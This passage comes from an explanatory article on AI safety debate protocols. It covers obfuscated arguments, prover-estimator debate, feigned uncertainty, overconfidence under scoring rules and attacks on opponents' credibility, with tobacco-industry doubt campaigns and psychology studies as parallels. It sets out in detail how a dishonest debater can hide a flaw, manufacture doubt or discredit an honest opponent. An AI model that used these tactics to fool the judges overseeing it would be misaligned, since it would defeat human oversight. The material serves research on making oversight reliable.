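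A sealed coin is enough to show the principle. Suppose somebody has tossed a coin inside a box, and a liar who wants to prove that the Moon is made of cheese argues:

1. The coin landed heads.
2. If the coin landed heads, the Moon is made of cheese.

In logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So step 2 is false if the coin landed heads, and step 1 is false if it landed tails. Exactly one step is false, but nobody can tell which without opening the box.

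In Barnes and Christiano's version, F is the false claim and A is any statement with a 50% chance of being true. The liar argues that A is true and that A implies F. To defend those two steps, the liar picks two more such statements, B and C, and splits each step in two:

- **1.1** B implies A.
- **1.2** If B implies A, then A is true.
- **2.1** C implies that A implies F.
- **2.2** If C implies that A implies F, then A implies F.

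The first two steps together prove A, and the last two prove that A implies F, so the reasoning is valid. But one of the four steps is always false, and neither debater knows the facts that determine which one.

| A | The other statement that matters | The only false step |
|---|---|---|
| False | B is true | 1.1 |
| False | B is false | 1.2 |
| True | C is true | 2.1 |
| True | C is false | 2.2 |

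A liar can hide a false claim by splitting it into two steps, only one of which is false, and then splitting every step again. Each round doubles the number of steps without adding another error. After ten rounds there are 1,024 steps and one of them is false, so checking a single step at random finds it about 0.1% of the time. An honest debater who knew where the error was could reach it by choosing the correct half of the argument ten times in a row. A debater who had to guess each time would have the same one-in-1,024 chance as the random check.

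Barnes and Christiano changed their scoring so that an honest debater could describe this situation accurately. The debater can say that A has a 50% chance of being true and that, if A is true, "A implies F" is certainly false. This doesn't help the judge much, because once everyone accepts A, arguing about whether A implies F is the same as arguing about F, the claim the debate started with.

Debates about counting primes also go wrong when the debaters' abilities are limited, as a similar counting problem from Barnes and colleagues shows. Suppose both debaters know how many primes there are in an enormous range, but otherwise they can count exactly only in short intervals and must estimate in longer ones. The liar overstates the total by ten and divides the excess evenly between the two halves of the range. The honest debater knows the total is wrong, but their estimates are too rough to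 show which half to dispute. If the debaters keep splitting the range until there are 1,024 short intervals, only about ten will contain an error, so an honest debater who guesses at each split has about a 1% chance of ending up in one of them.

In another example, a computer can quickly prove that a large number isn't prime without finding its factors, which may be practically impossible. A liar who says that the number is prime can divide the possible factors into ranges and claim that each range contains none. At least one of those claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to say which. Barnes and Christiano didn't think this particular argument would cause much trouble. The honest debater could explain that testing whether a number is prime is far easier than factoring it, so the judge should expect errors in the proof of the test to be easier to find.

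### The same problem in physics

In an ordinary debate, a liar has to choose subclaims that sound relevant, and Barnes and Christiano describe how. The liar picks a subclaim that is probably true if the liar's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and should support the answer if everyone accepts it. The liar then defends it with further subclaims chosen in the same way. After enough repetitions, the liar is either defending something true or has collected so many false assumptions that the answer follows easily.

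As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this worked for every physics question they were studying. They wrote out arguments of this kind for puzzles about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. At the early branches it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it without reading every step.

The problem can also arise without a recipe. Barnes ran into it while playing both sides of a debate about whether water squirts equally far from two pipes. Barnes believed that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could use the difference to build a perpetual motion machine. Playing the dishonest side, Barnes appealed to Bernoulli's principle, under which pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, provided that height doesn't change and no energy is lost. This suggested that one pipe had higher pressure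 and would therefore squirt water farther. Playing the honest side, Barnes was fairly sure that this was wrong but could not find the faulty step.

The perpetual motion argument is short and convincing, so it might have won the debate anyway, but Barnes and colleagues were reluctant to rely on that. The judge would have had to compare the strength of two whole arguments about a subject they don't understand. Debate is meant to reduce such a decision to one small claim the judge can check.

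### Why honest arguments can look the same

A judge who refused to trust any long argument that depends on every step being right would also reject many honest arguments. When Barnes and Christiano started writing out honest arguments for physics answers, they reached about 30 steps with less than half of the argument finished. The two sides hardly disagreed on the final steps, where the largest gap was between about 100% and 96%. To favor the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

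Honest arguments get long because experts don't usually reason in steps that a beginner can check. A physicist may recognize the right approach from experience and be justifiably confident in the answer. To convince someone without that experience, the physicist has to replace each shortcut with an explicit argument, which may look nothing like the original reasoning. So a judge can't spot a liar by asking whether the argument shows how the debater reached the answer.

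Whether a complicated argument is sound or flawed, the judge hears one debater say that it probably has no flaws and the other say that it probably has one somewhere. Checking a few steps barely helps. Suppose the judge thinks an argument of 1,024 steps is equally likely to have no false steps or exactly one. If the judge checks 100 steps at random and finds no errors, the probability that the argument is sound rises only from 50% to about 53%.

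A liar can exploit whichever rule the judge uses for unresolved cases. If the judge accepts an argument unless someone finds an error, the liar wins by hiding one. If the judge rejects an argument whenever someone insists that it contains an undiscovered error, the liar can defeat a sound argument by claiming that it has one.

One reader suggested that instead of answering the liar's claims, the honest debater should start a new debate about whether the liar's argument is obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step but expected the honest debater's reasons to be hard to defend. For example, a physicist who has solved many problems might feel that one way of setting up a question tends to get messy. That feeling may be good evidence, but a judge can't check it.

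Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can support a large argument only when a random search would be likely to find any flaw. This is true of small arguments and of robust ones, which fail only if many steps are wrong. If an argument can fail only when at least a tenth of its steps are wrong, 44 random checks have a 99% chance of finding an error in one that fails. They believe many important decisions don't rest on either kind of argument.

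### How common is the problem?

The New York researchers did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem. Judges got 24 debates wrong, and the researchers tagged only one of those as confusing. But the debates were about stories, and an honest debater who has read the story can usually quote a passage that contradicts the liar. The result shows that liars have little chance to obfuscate in some subjects. It is much weaker evidence about physics, or any other subject in which an expert's confidence comes from long reasoning or experience.

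The evidence from OpenAI is also limited. Barnes said the team hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the physics arguments. In the Bernoulli case, the only person who failed to find the error was the one who had made the argument.

Barnes returned to the question in a discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), which briefly describes a newer protocol. Barnes thought it plausible that the recipe doesn't work for every false claim, and that the honest debaters at OpenAI had used poor tactics. They might have done better with several independent lines of evidence instead of one long chain. Irving replied that later experiments had been too weak in various ways to detect the problem. Barnes wanted future experiments to use well-trained judges and test whether those judges get the right answer almost every time. An experiment that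 aims for a statistically significant improvement over a baseline needs many debates, so each one has to be shallow and use few resources.

It seems that obfuscated arguments are possible in principle and that capable people have built plausible ones in at least one subject. Nobody has measured how often a liar could build one that a second expert can't refute.

### Prover-estimator debate

One way to avoid the problem is to make debaters write out their whole argument. For example, a programmer defending a piece of code would have to document how and why every part works. Nobody then has to guess which part to examine, but the method only works for arguments short enough to write out.

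Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, kept the splitting of claims into subclaims but changed who has to find the error. The prover, Alice, splits the claims and chooses which subclaim to pursue. The estimator, Bob, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true, not where a mistake is.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the correct answer is yes.
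2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into a few subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims. He can also say how they depend on each other, for example that exactly one of them is false.
4. Alice picks the subclaim on which she thinks Bob is most wrong, and they repeat the procedure with that subclaim.
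5. After a fixed number of rounds, the human judge decides whether the last subclaim is true.

In the last round, Alice's reward is

R = s × (t − p)

where p is Bob's probability, t is 1 if the judge finds the claim true and 0 if not, and s is +1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. She therefore profits only if Bob's estimate is wrong and she knows in which direction.

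The earlier rounds have no human verdict, so the system checks Bob's estimates against each other. It randomly draws answers to the subclaims using his new probabilities, works out what they imply about the claim above, and uses the result as t. Bob loses money if his estimates for the parts contradict his estimate for the whole in the direction Alice predicted. Later rounds carry larger rewards, so an honest Alice can recover earlier losses when Bob contradicts himself or faces the judge. She also gets a small reward at the start if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's first estimate, which gives her a reason to answer correctly when Bob's estimates are good.

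The protocol also borrows from copy cross-examination by making Alice supply the details of her proof in the last round without seeing the rest of the debate, so she can't adjust them to suit the point in dispute.

The four-step logic argument shows why hiding the flaw no longer pays. Under the older rules, Bob had to choose a step to attack, and he had a one-in-four chance of choosing the false one. Now he can say that each step is 75% likely to be true and that exactly one is false, which means that the argument as a whole fails. Alice then has to find something wrong with his numbers. If she says that 75% is too low for some step, she gains 0.25 when the step is true and loses 0.75 when it is false. On average she gets

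0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0

and the same is true if she says "too high". Alice could make money if she knew which step was false, but then the flaw would no longer be hidden from both of them.

Code reviewers do something similar when they face an enormous function that nobody fully understands. They may not find a bug, but they can say there probably is one and ask for tests. If the author can't provide convincing tests, they can reject the code without finding the bug.

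### What the theorem guarantees

The guarantee depends on how sensitive an argument is to small errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being answered wrongly. When ρ is small, a few mistakes are unlikely to change the conclusion.

Suppose someone claims that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two-thirds of them do. To reverse the majority, a quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong. If the wrong ones are chosen at random, each favorable study has a 25% chance of being wrong and the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 4. It stays at 4 however many studies there are, but for an argument that needs every step to be true, ρ equals the number of steps.

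The theorem has one part for an honest Alice and one for a dishonest one. If Alice tells the truth, can answer all the subclaims and has a stable argument, her expected reward is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d + 1 is the number of levels in the debate, and no Bob can push it lower. If she sometimes lies, there is a Bob who can hold her average reward to

(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

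where η is a margin that Bob can shrink by doing more computation. An Alice who answers 80% of questions correctly can therefore earn at most 80% of the honest reward, plus the margin. If training finds the best strategies for both players, Alice will answer almost all questions correctly. This is a statement about averages, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular question.

The second part of the theorem holds even when the argument isn't stable, so Bob can beat a liar who obfuscates. To prove it, Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct a suitable Bob. They start with equal probabilities for every possible set of answers, look for any way Alice could tell Bob's estimates from the truth, correct the estimates, and repeat. They show that this takes a limited number of corrections, so the finished Bob needs only moderately more computation than Alice. But nobody can carry out the construction,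 because every correction requires knowing the truth. The proof shows that a good Bob exists, but he would still have to be found through training.

Bob's computation also grows very quickly with q, the number of subclaims per round. The amount of computation includes a factor of q × 2³ᑫ, which is 128 for two subclaims and more than ten billion for ten.

The 2025 version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly. Three co-authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed the error, and the corrected paper is dated July 2026. The definition above is the corrected one.

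### What the stability assumption excludes

Bob's defense against an obfuscated argument also works against some honest ones. If a correct proof has 1,024 steps, all of which must be true, Bob can say that each step is 99.9% likely to be true and that exactly one of them is false. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but almost right about every step, so Alice gains little by challenging him.

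Splitting the proof in two ten times doesn't avoid this. Both halves of every split must be true, so ρ is 2 at each stage and an honest Alice is guaranteed a reward of only 1/2¹¹, or about 0.0005. Bob's margin η has to be smaller than that for lying to be clearly worse than honesty. Since his computation grows with 1/η², a margin that small multiplies it by more than four million. The protocol can therefore handle a fragile argument in theory, but the computation grows so fast that in practice it has to reject long ones.

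Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this for the sake of safety, because the protocol can't distinguish a true fragile argument from a false one. They hope most questions fall into two groups. For mathematical claims, debaters could supply proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. For claims that rest on a lot of imperfect evidence, as in much of science, they could use prover-estimator debate.

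This leaves the problem of finding enough independent evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving note that someone would need a reason to believe the pieces of evidence are independent, and they ask whether a human judge could tell. Three reports may look like independent evidence even though they all rely on the same faulty measurement.

Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of how serious obfuscated arguments are. The original problem was telling a sound long argument from an obfuscated one, and a protocol that rejects both doesn't solve it. Barnes also called the paper's title a bit misleading. Jacob Pfau, another researcher in the discussion, thought the result should be significant news to most people who knew about the problem, unless they had already realized that the problem threatened only a protocol's ability to accept true answers. They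 disagree mainly about what counts as a solution. The protocol is real progress if the aim is to stop training from rewarding liars, but it falls short if the aim is to learn everything an expert knows, because it leaves out whatever the expert can justify only through a long chain of reasoning or an intuition.

The protocol also assumes that Alice and Bob know the same things. Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that they are supposed to be the same or similar models, and that Bob should be able to see Alice's reasoning or the information she was given. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may be able to make arguments Bob can't defend against.

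*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), which proposes another debate protocol, still credits the earlier prover-estimator debate with avoiding obfuscated arguments only for problems that split into sufficiently stable parts.

### Does it work in training?

In 2025, Marie Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case based on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the sketch combines theoretical guarantees with experiments but still has many gaps. One unresolved question is whether training can produce players who behave as the theorem requires.

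Guan and Hou (2026) tried to find out in *When Debate Fails*. They used questions from QuALITY, the same collection of reading questions as the New York debates, and two copies of a small language model with one billion parameters, one as the prover and the other as the estimator. Larger commercial models replaced the human judge and voted on the final claims. After every round of debates, Guan and Hou trained the estimator to bring its probabilities closer to the judge models' verdicts. After every fifth round, they trained the prover to earn more reward.

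Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and a measure of its distance from the original model stayed almost flat, so it was playing much as it had before training. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, although the largest trained for only 120 rounds, which took four days.

A transcript from the three-billion-parameter version helps explain why. The prover's first subclaim didn't represent the original claim properly, and the next had little to do with the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it had access to the whole passage. The theorem assumes that the prover can break a claim into relevant parts and that the estimator can judge them, but neither could do so in this experiment.

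In their abstract, Guan and Hou say that the agents settled into degenerate strategies, some of which exploited the estimator's weaknesses. But in their results, the prover barely changed during training, so it didn't learn to exploit any weaknesses. Guan and Hou also argue that the failure comes from a mismatch between the rewards and the way models learn, not from the models' size. Yet they list small models and limited computing power among the likely causes, and they didn't test a model good enough at the task to separate the two explanations.

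They do say that the results don't refute prover-estimator debate. They kept the debates short, which left out the long arguments where flaws are easiest to hide, and they did not measure obfuscation. For future work, they suggest getting the judge models, the splitting of claims and the estimator working separately before training the two players together, and only then testing the protocol on long arguments with deliberately hidden flaws.

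## How does pretended uncertainty protect a false answer?

An obfuscated argument leaves an honest debater unsure where the mistake is. A liar can also pretend to be unsure, and "I don't know" contains no claim about the subject that an opponent could disprove. Sometimes the liar denies knowing something, as when a witness who remembers a meeting says "I do not recall", or a debater who has found the decisive passage calls the story unclear. Sometimes the liar says that nobody can know, perhaps claiming that the science isn't settled. And sometimes the liar confuses the matter until the judge gives up.

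### Denying knowledge

Samuel Bronston's answer about his company's bank account visibly didn't answer the question, but "I do not recall" can answer almost any question. It misstates only the speaker's memory, which nobody else can inspect. In American law, a witness who falsely claims not to remember can be guilty of perjury, but the prosecutor has to prove what the witness remembered at the time.

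The speaker's manner doesn't help the judge much either, and in a written debate the judge can't see it. *What Have We Learned About Cues to Deception?* surveyed 50 active deception researchers, and the only point that more than 80% agreed on was that looking away is not generally a useful sign of lying.

Honest experts also sometimes have good reason to call a text unclear. After each New York debate, the debaters rated whether the official answer was correct. Michael and colleagues report that debaters called the question totally ambiguous in 10% of the ratings and leaned towards the official answer being wrong in another 3%.

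Suppose honest consultants call the story unclear in 13% of their sessions. If dishonest consultants do so in half of theirs, a judge who hears this claim should raise the probability of dishonesty from 50% to 79%. If dishonest consultants also do so in only 13%, the judge learns nothing from the claim. A careful liar therefore has to use the tactic about as rarely as honest consultants do, but can save it for the questions that matter most.

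### Who gains from a draw

Doubt protects a false answer only if an undecided judge does what the liar wants. That depends on the burden of proof, the rule about which side loses when the judge can't decide. In a criminal trial the prosecution carries the burden, so the defense can win by raising reasonable doubt, without showing what really happened. A company is in a similar position if a regulator must prove that its product is harmful before restricting it. *The science of spin* notes that when organizations manufacture doubt, the resulting confusion delays actions that threaten them. Doubt would not help a drug company that had to prove its product safe before selling it.

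In a debate, both sides defend an answer, so neither has an obvious burden of proof. But a draw still helps whoever expected to lose. The New York debaters' score was the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final probability for their answer.

| Judge's probability for the false answer | Liar's score | Honest debater's score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −3.32 | −0.15 |
| 50% | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 90% | −0.15 | −3.32 |

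Under this score, a liar who is losing badly gains more by confusing the judge than by persuading them. Confusing the judge into a draw gains the liar 2.32 points, and going on to convince the judge adds only 0.85.

Michael and colleagues suggest that, in the worst case, judges could decide a debate only when one side gives positive proof. A liar could then no longer win just because nobody refuted the argument. But they concede that this rule gives up some of the power of the original proposal, in which an opponent's failure to refute a claim counts as evidence for it. It would also leave more debates without a verdict, which helps a liar who only wants delay.

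### How tobacco companies manufactured doubt

American cigarette companies are the best-documented case of people claiming that nobody can know the answer. In 1954, after researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer, the companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee with help from John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill persuaded their chief executives that supporting science would be better than shunning it. They could fund research that amplified the skeptics, which was more respectable than attacking scientists.

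The committee later became the Council for Tobacco Research. Laura Miller, writing for PR Watch, quotes an internal council memo that government lawyers presented on the first day of a racketeering trial against the industry. The memo described the most important type of news story as one that "casts doubt on the cause and effect theory of smoking and cancer".

The best-known statement of the strategy is "Doubt is our product", from a 1969 proposal at the cigarette company Brown & Williamson. The writer thought doubt was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" about smoking and disease in the public's mind. According to SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, the plan was to put text about smoking and health into cigarette advertisements. The company developed such advertisements for its KOOL brand and tested them on focus groups.

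The surrounding documents cast some doubt on the common reading of the sentence as a confession. The project's first objective was to remove "the false conviction that cigarette smoking causes lung cancer", and the proposal's writer looked forward to telling the public "the real facts". The writer, who SourceWatch guesses was a marketing manager, may have believed that smoking didn't cause lung cancer. The proposal proves that the company wanted to create a controversy, but not that its writer knew cigarettes caused cancer.

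The evidence at the racketeering trial was much broader. In 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler found that the tobacco companies had publicly denied dangers they acknowledged internally. She ruled that they had formed a continuing illegal "enterprise", as *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report* recounts.

In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe Frederick Seitz, a physicist who ran a research program for the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds and later disputed the evidence on global warming. *Social Studies of Science and denialism* cites the book for the view that other groups adopted the tobacco industry's "playbook".

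Tobacco companies had once gained from saying that nobody could know whether smoking was dangerous, but they needed a different argument when smokers began suing. In Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007), the historian Robert Proctor describes the new defense as "everyone knew but no one had proof". If the danger had always been common knowledge, smokers had only themselves to blame.

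The campaign also led some people to give up on the evidence. According to *The Policy Dystopia Model*, uncritical news reports about tobacco "controversies" led some readers who couldn't assess the studies to conclude that science can support any position. These readers no longer give weight to research that contradicts the industry's claims, so the campaign works even if they don't believe those claims.

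### Standards that no evidence could meet

A more technical way to claim that nobody can know is to demand proof that can't exist. When studies found that second-hand smoke was harmful, the tobacco industry promoted rules for "sound science" that rejected any result with a relative risk of 2 or less. Relative risk is the rate of a disease among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people. *The Science for Profit Model* gives the relative risks from second-hand smoke as about 1.2 for lung cancer and 1.3 for heart disease, both below the cutoff.

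Better research could not have met this demand, because even a perfect study of heart disease would have found a relative risk of 1.3. Yet if 100 out of every 1,000 unexposed people developed heart disease, a relative risk of 1.3 would mean 30 extra cases among every 1,000 exposed people.

The demand sounded reasonable because honest epidemiologists are also wary of small relative risks. People who live with smokers may differ from other people in diet or income, which could produce a small effect. Epidemiologists usually respond by checking whether studies with different weaknesses agree.

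*Representation and Misrepresentation of Scientific Evidence in Contemporary Tobacco Regulation* found that when Britain consulted on standardized cigarette packaging, two tobacco companies held individual studies to "unrealistic and perfectionist criteria" and disregarded how consistent the studies were. They also left out the industry's own research on packaging. Such selective strictness is better evidence that someone is pretending to doubt than the doubt itself, but a judge can notice it only by seeing how the same speaker treats other evidence.

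### False balance

A liar can also make a settled question look open by getting equal space for both sides. *Use of evidence and expertise in UK climate governance* defines false balance as presenting two sides as "more equal than is justified by the evidence". Journalists often do this because they are trying to be fair.

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether exact figures would prevent the problem. He told 393 people how a panel of economists had voted on one of four statements. The economists largely agreed on two of the statements and were divided on the other two. For example, 93% thought a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2% disagreed.

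About half of the participants also read one comment from each side. These participants saw less agreement among the economists on the two consensus statements, even though they could see the percentages, but the comments made little difference on the divided ones. The effect was small, accounting for roughly 3% of the variation in ratings (partial η² = 0.028). Koehler suggests that people may give too much weight to a dissenting comment even when they know why it is there, or that any visible conflict may make them feel unsure.

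In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017) used a mock news article that gave climate scientists and contrarians equal treatment. Some of the 714 participants first read a statement that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, a warning about false balance, or both.

| What participants read | Average estimate of scientific agreement |
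|---|---|
| No misleading article | 68.9% |
| Article only | 63.5% |
| Warning, then article | 70.0% |
| The 97% figure, then article | 86.1% |
| The 97% figure and warning, then article | 83.9% |

The article alone lowered the estimate by about a quarter of a standard deviation (p = 0.046) but had no statistically significant effect on acceptance of climate change or support for climate policy. This is weak evidence that a single balanced article changes what people believe about the climate, although it may do so indirectly. *New evidence for the Gateway (mis)Belief Model* (Dolan, 2025) reports a study in which misinformation lowered perceived consensus, which in turn tended to lower belief in human-caused climate change.

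*Fore! Does forewarning inoculate people against the false balance effect?* (Han, Snook and Day, 2026) supports Koehler's result with an experiment on a different subject. The researchers gave 307 people a media report that nearly 90% of experts consider body language an unreliable sign of lying. Adding three comments from each side still lowered how much agreement people perceived among experts and reduced support for policies based on the consensus.

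Experiments on warnings have had mixed results. Han and colleagues found that a warning about fake debates had minimal effect. In *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (2020), Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch had 887 people, mostly German students, watch a mock television discussion about vaccination against an invented disease. In the two experiments that used warnings, they reduced the damage from denialist messages on most measures, but only slightly. Having five advocates of vaccination face one denier, instead of three on each side, made no reliable difference.

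Telling people where most of the evidence lies seems more useful. In three experiments, Imundo found that contrarian views lowered perceived consensus about climate change even when presented with a consensus view, but not when participants then read a statement about the weight of evidence. This is compatible with Koehler's finding that people who had the exact figures and the comments saw less agreement than people who had only the figures. The figures can still help a lot even if the comments reduce their effect.

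A debate between two experts also gives the false answer half of the space, but *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debates about COVID-19 moved judges' confidence towards the truth more effectively than a single adviser did. Judges of a debate see the experts answer each other and have to decide who is right, whereas participants in Koehler's experiment saw no such exchange and had to estimate how widely the experts agreed. The risk of false balance is probably greatest when judges can't follow the exchange and are left with two experts who disagree.

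### Claiming too much certainty

An honest debater who admits a small doubt is also vulnerable to a liar who admits almost none. Barnes and Christiano describe a claim that has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the liar says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever was closer to the outcome, the liar wins whenever the claim is true, which is 98% of the time. Training debaters to win as often as possible would therefore teach them to exaggerate.

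Slightly exaggerating the probability of each step can make a long, weak argument look sound. An argument that needs 50 independent steps, each 98% likely to be true, has only about a 36% chance of being sound. If the liar claims that each step is 99.99% likely, the argument appears to have a 99.5% chance.

Barnes and Christiano's solution was to score the debaters' stated probabilities with a proper scoring rule, which rewards honesty on average. The New York judges' logarithmic score is an example.

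| Outcome | Chance | Score for saying 98% | Score for saying 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim is true | 98% | −0.03 | −0.0001 |
| Claim is false | 2% | −5.64 | −13.29 |
| Average | | −0.14 | −0.27 |

The liar still does slightly better 98% of the time, but loses so much on the rare false claim that honesty scores higher on average. So training has to reward the total score, not the number of wins.

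This works only if somebody finds out whether the claim was true. If the judge accepts every true claim but catches fewer than 19% of the false ones, the liar comes out ahead. Making mistakes equally common in both directions isn't enough either. If the judge is wrong 10% of the time either way, a claim with a 98% chance of being true has only an 88% chance of a favorable verdict. A debater who says 88% then averages −0.52, while an honest one who says 98% averages −0.68. The score now rewards predicting the judge's verdict, and the judge may be the person the liar is trying to fool.

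### Can a judge tell pretended doubt from real doubt?

Asking an expert for a probability at least replaces "it's unclear" with an answer that a judge can score later. A liar who is 99% sure of a fact but claims to be 60% sure will score −0.74 on average, compared with −0.08 for telling the truth. But a single answer of 60% doesn't expose the liar, because an honest expert might give it too. A judge can detect the pretense only over many questions with known answers, if the claims the expert rated at 60% prove true much more often than that. A liar who is honest on those questions and pretends only on the important one will still have a good record.

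The judge can also ask what evidence would settle the matter. Someone with a real doubt can often name a test, while someone who is stalling may avoid the question. The debater Barnes and colleagues describe, who pretended not to understand "density varying", avoided it. A liar can also name a test that can't succeed, like a relative risk above 2, so the judge should also ask what the test would show if the claim were true.

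Penalizing debaters who ask for impossible evidence can also count against an honest expert. In Barnes and Christiano's example of a debate over whether an enormous number is prime, the honest debater can't say which of the liar's steps is wrong without factoring the number. The liar can claim the same difficulty with the honest proof, so the judge would penalize them both.

A judge who can't tell whether a doubt is real can only report low confidence. Michael and colleagues hoped that this would let debate "fail gracefully", with judges at least not becoming confident in a false answer. But their judges were consistently overconfident when they reported 90% confidence or more. Below that level, they tended to be too cautious in human debates and too confident in human consultancies.

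Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, measured how much accuracy improves when only confident judgments are kept. People read AI debates about unfamiliar scientific topics, chose an answer and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Overall, 61.3% of the answers were correct. Answers given with a confidence of at least 85 were correct 75.0% of the time, but made up only 27.6% of the total. These figures imply that about 56% of the remaining answers were correct, which is little better than guessing.

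Judges' confidence does help identify correct answers, but keeping only the confident answers means discarding nearly three-quarters of all answers, and a quarter of those kept are still wrong. Carro and colleagues didn't test debaters who feigned doubt. Such a debater could make this filter worse by lowering the confidence of judges who were right, so that more correct answers were discarded.

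## How do liars discredit honest opponents and win trust for themselves?

A judge who can't tell whether a claim or a doubt is genuine can still ask which speaker to trust. Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, cite earlier research suggesting that people without scientific training may have to decide whom to trust before they can decide which scientific claims are true. They divide trust into ability (whether the speaker knows enough), benevolence (whether they mean well) and integrity (whether they keep to acceptable principles).

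When a judge considers how honest each speaker seems, a liar with poor evidence can win by seeming honest or by making the honest side look dishonest. Judging the speaker is still often sensible, and the judge of "Muck Man" was right to hold the consultant's "dodginess around the quotes" against the false answer.

### Attacks on scientists

Ralph Barnes and colleagues gave 439 American students 12 invented or unfamiliar scientific claims. Six of the claims came with a sentence attacking the study, the scientist or both. In one, a Dr. Martinez said that a chemical in a foot powder reduced the risk of some cancers. Different versions added that the study had no control group, that Martinez had fabricated data, that the powder's maker had paid him as a consultant for over eight years, or that he was poorly trained or sloppy. Students then rated their attitude to the claim itself on a six-point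 scale. The researchers later repeated the experiment with 199 adults from a survey panel.

| What participants read | Fall in support, students | Fall in support, adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a flaw | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The scientist fabricated data in this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The scientist fabricated data in an earlier study | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The scientist had a conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
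| The scientist's degree came from a weak university | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Colleagues considered the scientist sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The first four attacks did not differ reliably from one another, and the last two had no reliable effect. The researchers had expected criticism of the study to do more damage than a purely personal attack, but a sentence about who paid the scientist did about as much. A liar can therefore cast doubt on a study without finding a flaw in it, even if the study is sound.

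Participants had some reason for doubt, since someone who has faked data before is more likely to have done so again, and a sponsor's money can bias research. Treating an old fabrication as seriously as one in the study itself is harder to justify, because an old fabrication only makes the new data doubtful, while fabricated data can't support a claim at all.

The experiments are weaker evidence that attacks on competence fail, because the sentences about fabrication cited investigators from the National Science Foundation, while the one about sloppiness reported only what other researchers felt. Participants may have been responding to how specific and official the accusation was. Nobody defended the scientists, so the experiments also didn't test how well a reply would work.

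An outright insult may also be less useful to a liar than a question. *Toward an experimental account of argumentation* describes the theory that an abusive attack looks more reasonable when it imitates legitimate questioning of an expert's authority. For example, "Who funded that study?" is a fair question, but a liar can ask it to imply that the funding was suspect.

### When the judge thinks the honest debater lied

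The New York debaters did not know whom they were facing, so they could not bring up an opponent's funding or past, though they could still accuse each other of lying.

One debate was about the meaning of the title of "Jupiter's Joke", a story in which a prisoner named Casey agrees to trade emeralds to scorpion-like creatures on Jupiter for their anti-gravity technology. The correct answer was that the creatures Casey's sentence forced him to face were less dangerous than everyone thought. The false answer was that they were tricking him and planned to hold him for ransom.

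In one debate, the honest debater, B, wrote that the emeralds were already on Jupiter. The dishonest debater wrote "B lied" and quoted a passage showing that they had been hidden on Mars. B admitted the mistake ("I read this too quickly") and pointed out that it didn't affect the answer. The judge still asked B to "reconcile the lie". After another round, the judge gave the false answer 90%, complaining that this was "the second time that B has been caught in a flat-out lie". The judge called that reason enough for the vote, but also found the false answer the more reasonable account of the story.

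It isn't clear what the second lie was. The judge may have counted one mistake twice, since the honest debater admitted it twice, or may have meant a claim about why the creatures' queen was angry, which the opponent disputed. On that point, the dishonest debater had misled the judge. To show that the queen had no love for humans, they quoted only her exclamation "An earthman?" The honest debater supplied her next words, "Like Pard Hoskins?", which suggest that she was angry about one man in particular. The judge counted the honest debater's irrelevant mistake as a lie but never mentioned the dishonest debater's relevant omission.

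### An honest debater who chose to lie

In the debate over "Stalemate in Space", the honest debater really did lie. In the story, Evelyn has infiltrated the household of Perat, an enemy nobleman who can probe minds. The correct answer was that Perat trusted her because she had fooled him, and the false one was that he manipulated her by probing her true consciousness. The honest debater had strong evidence, including a certified quote that Perat "had accepted her at her own face value".

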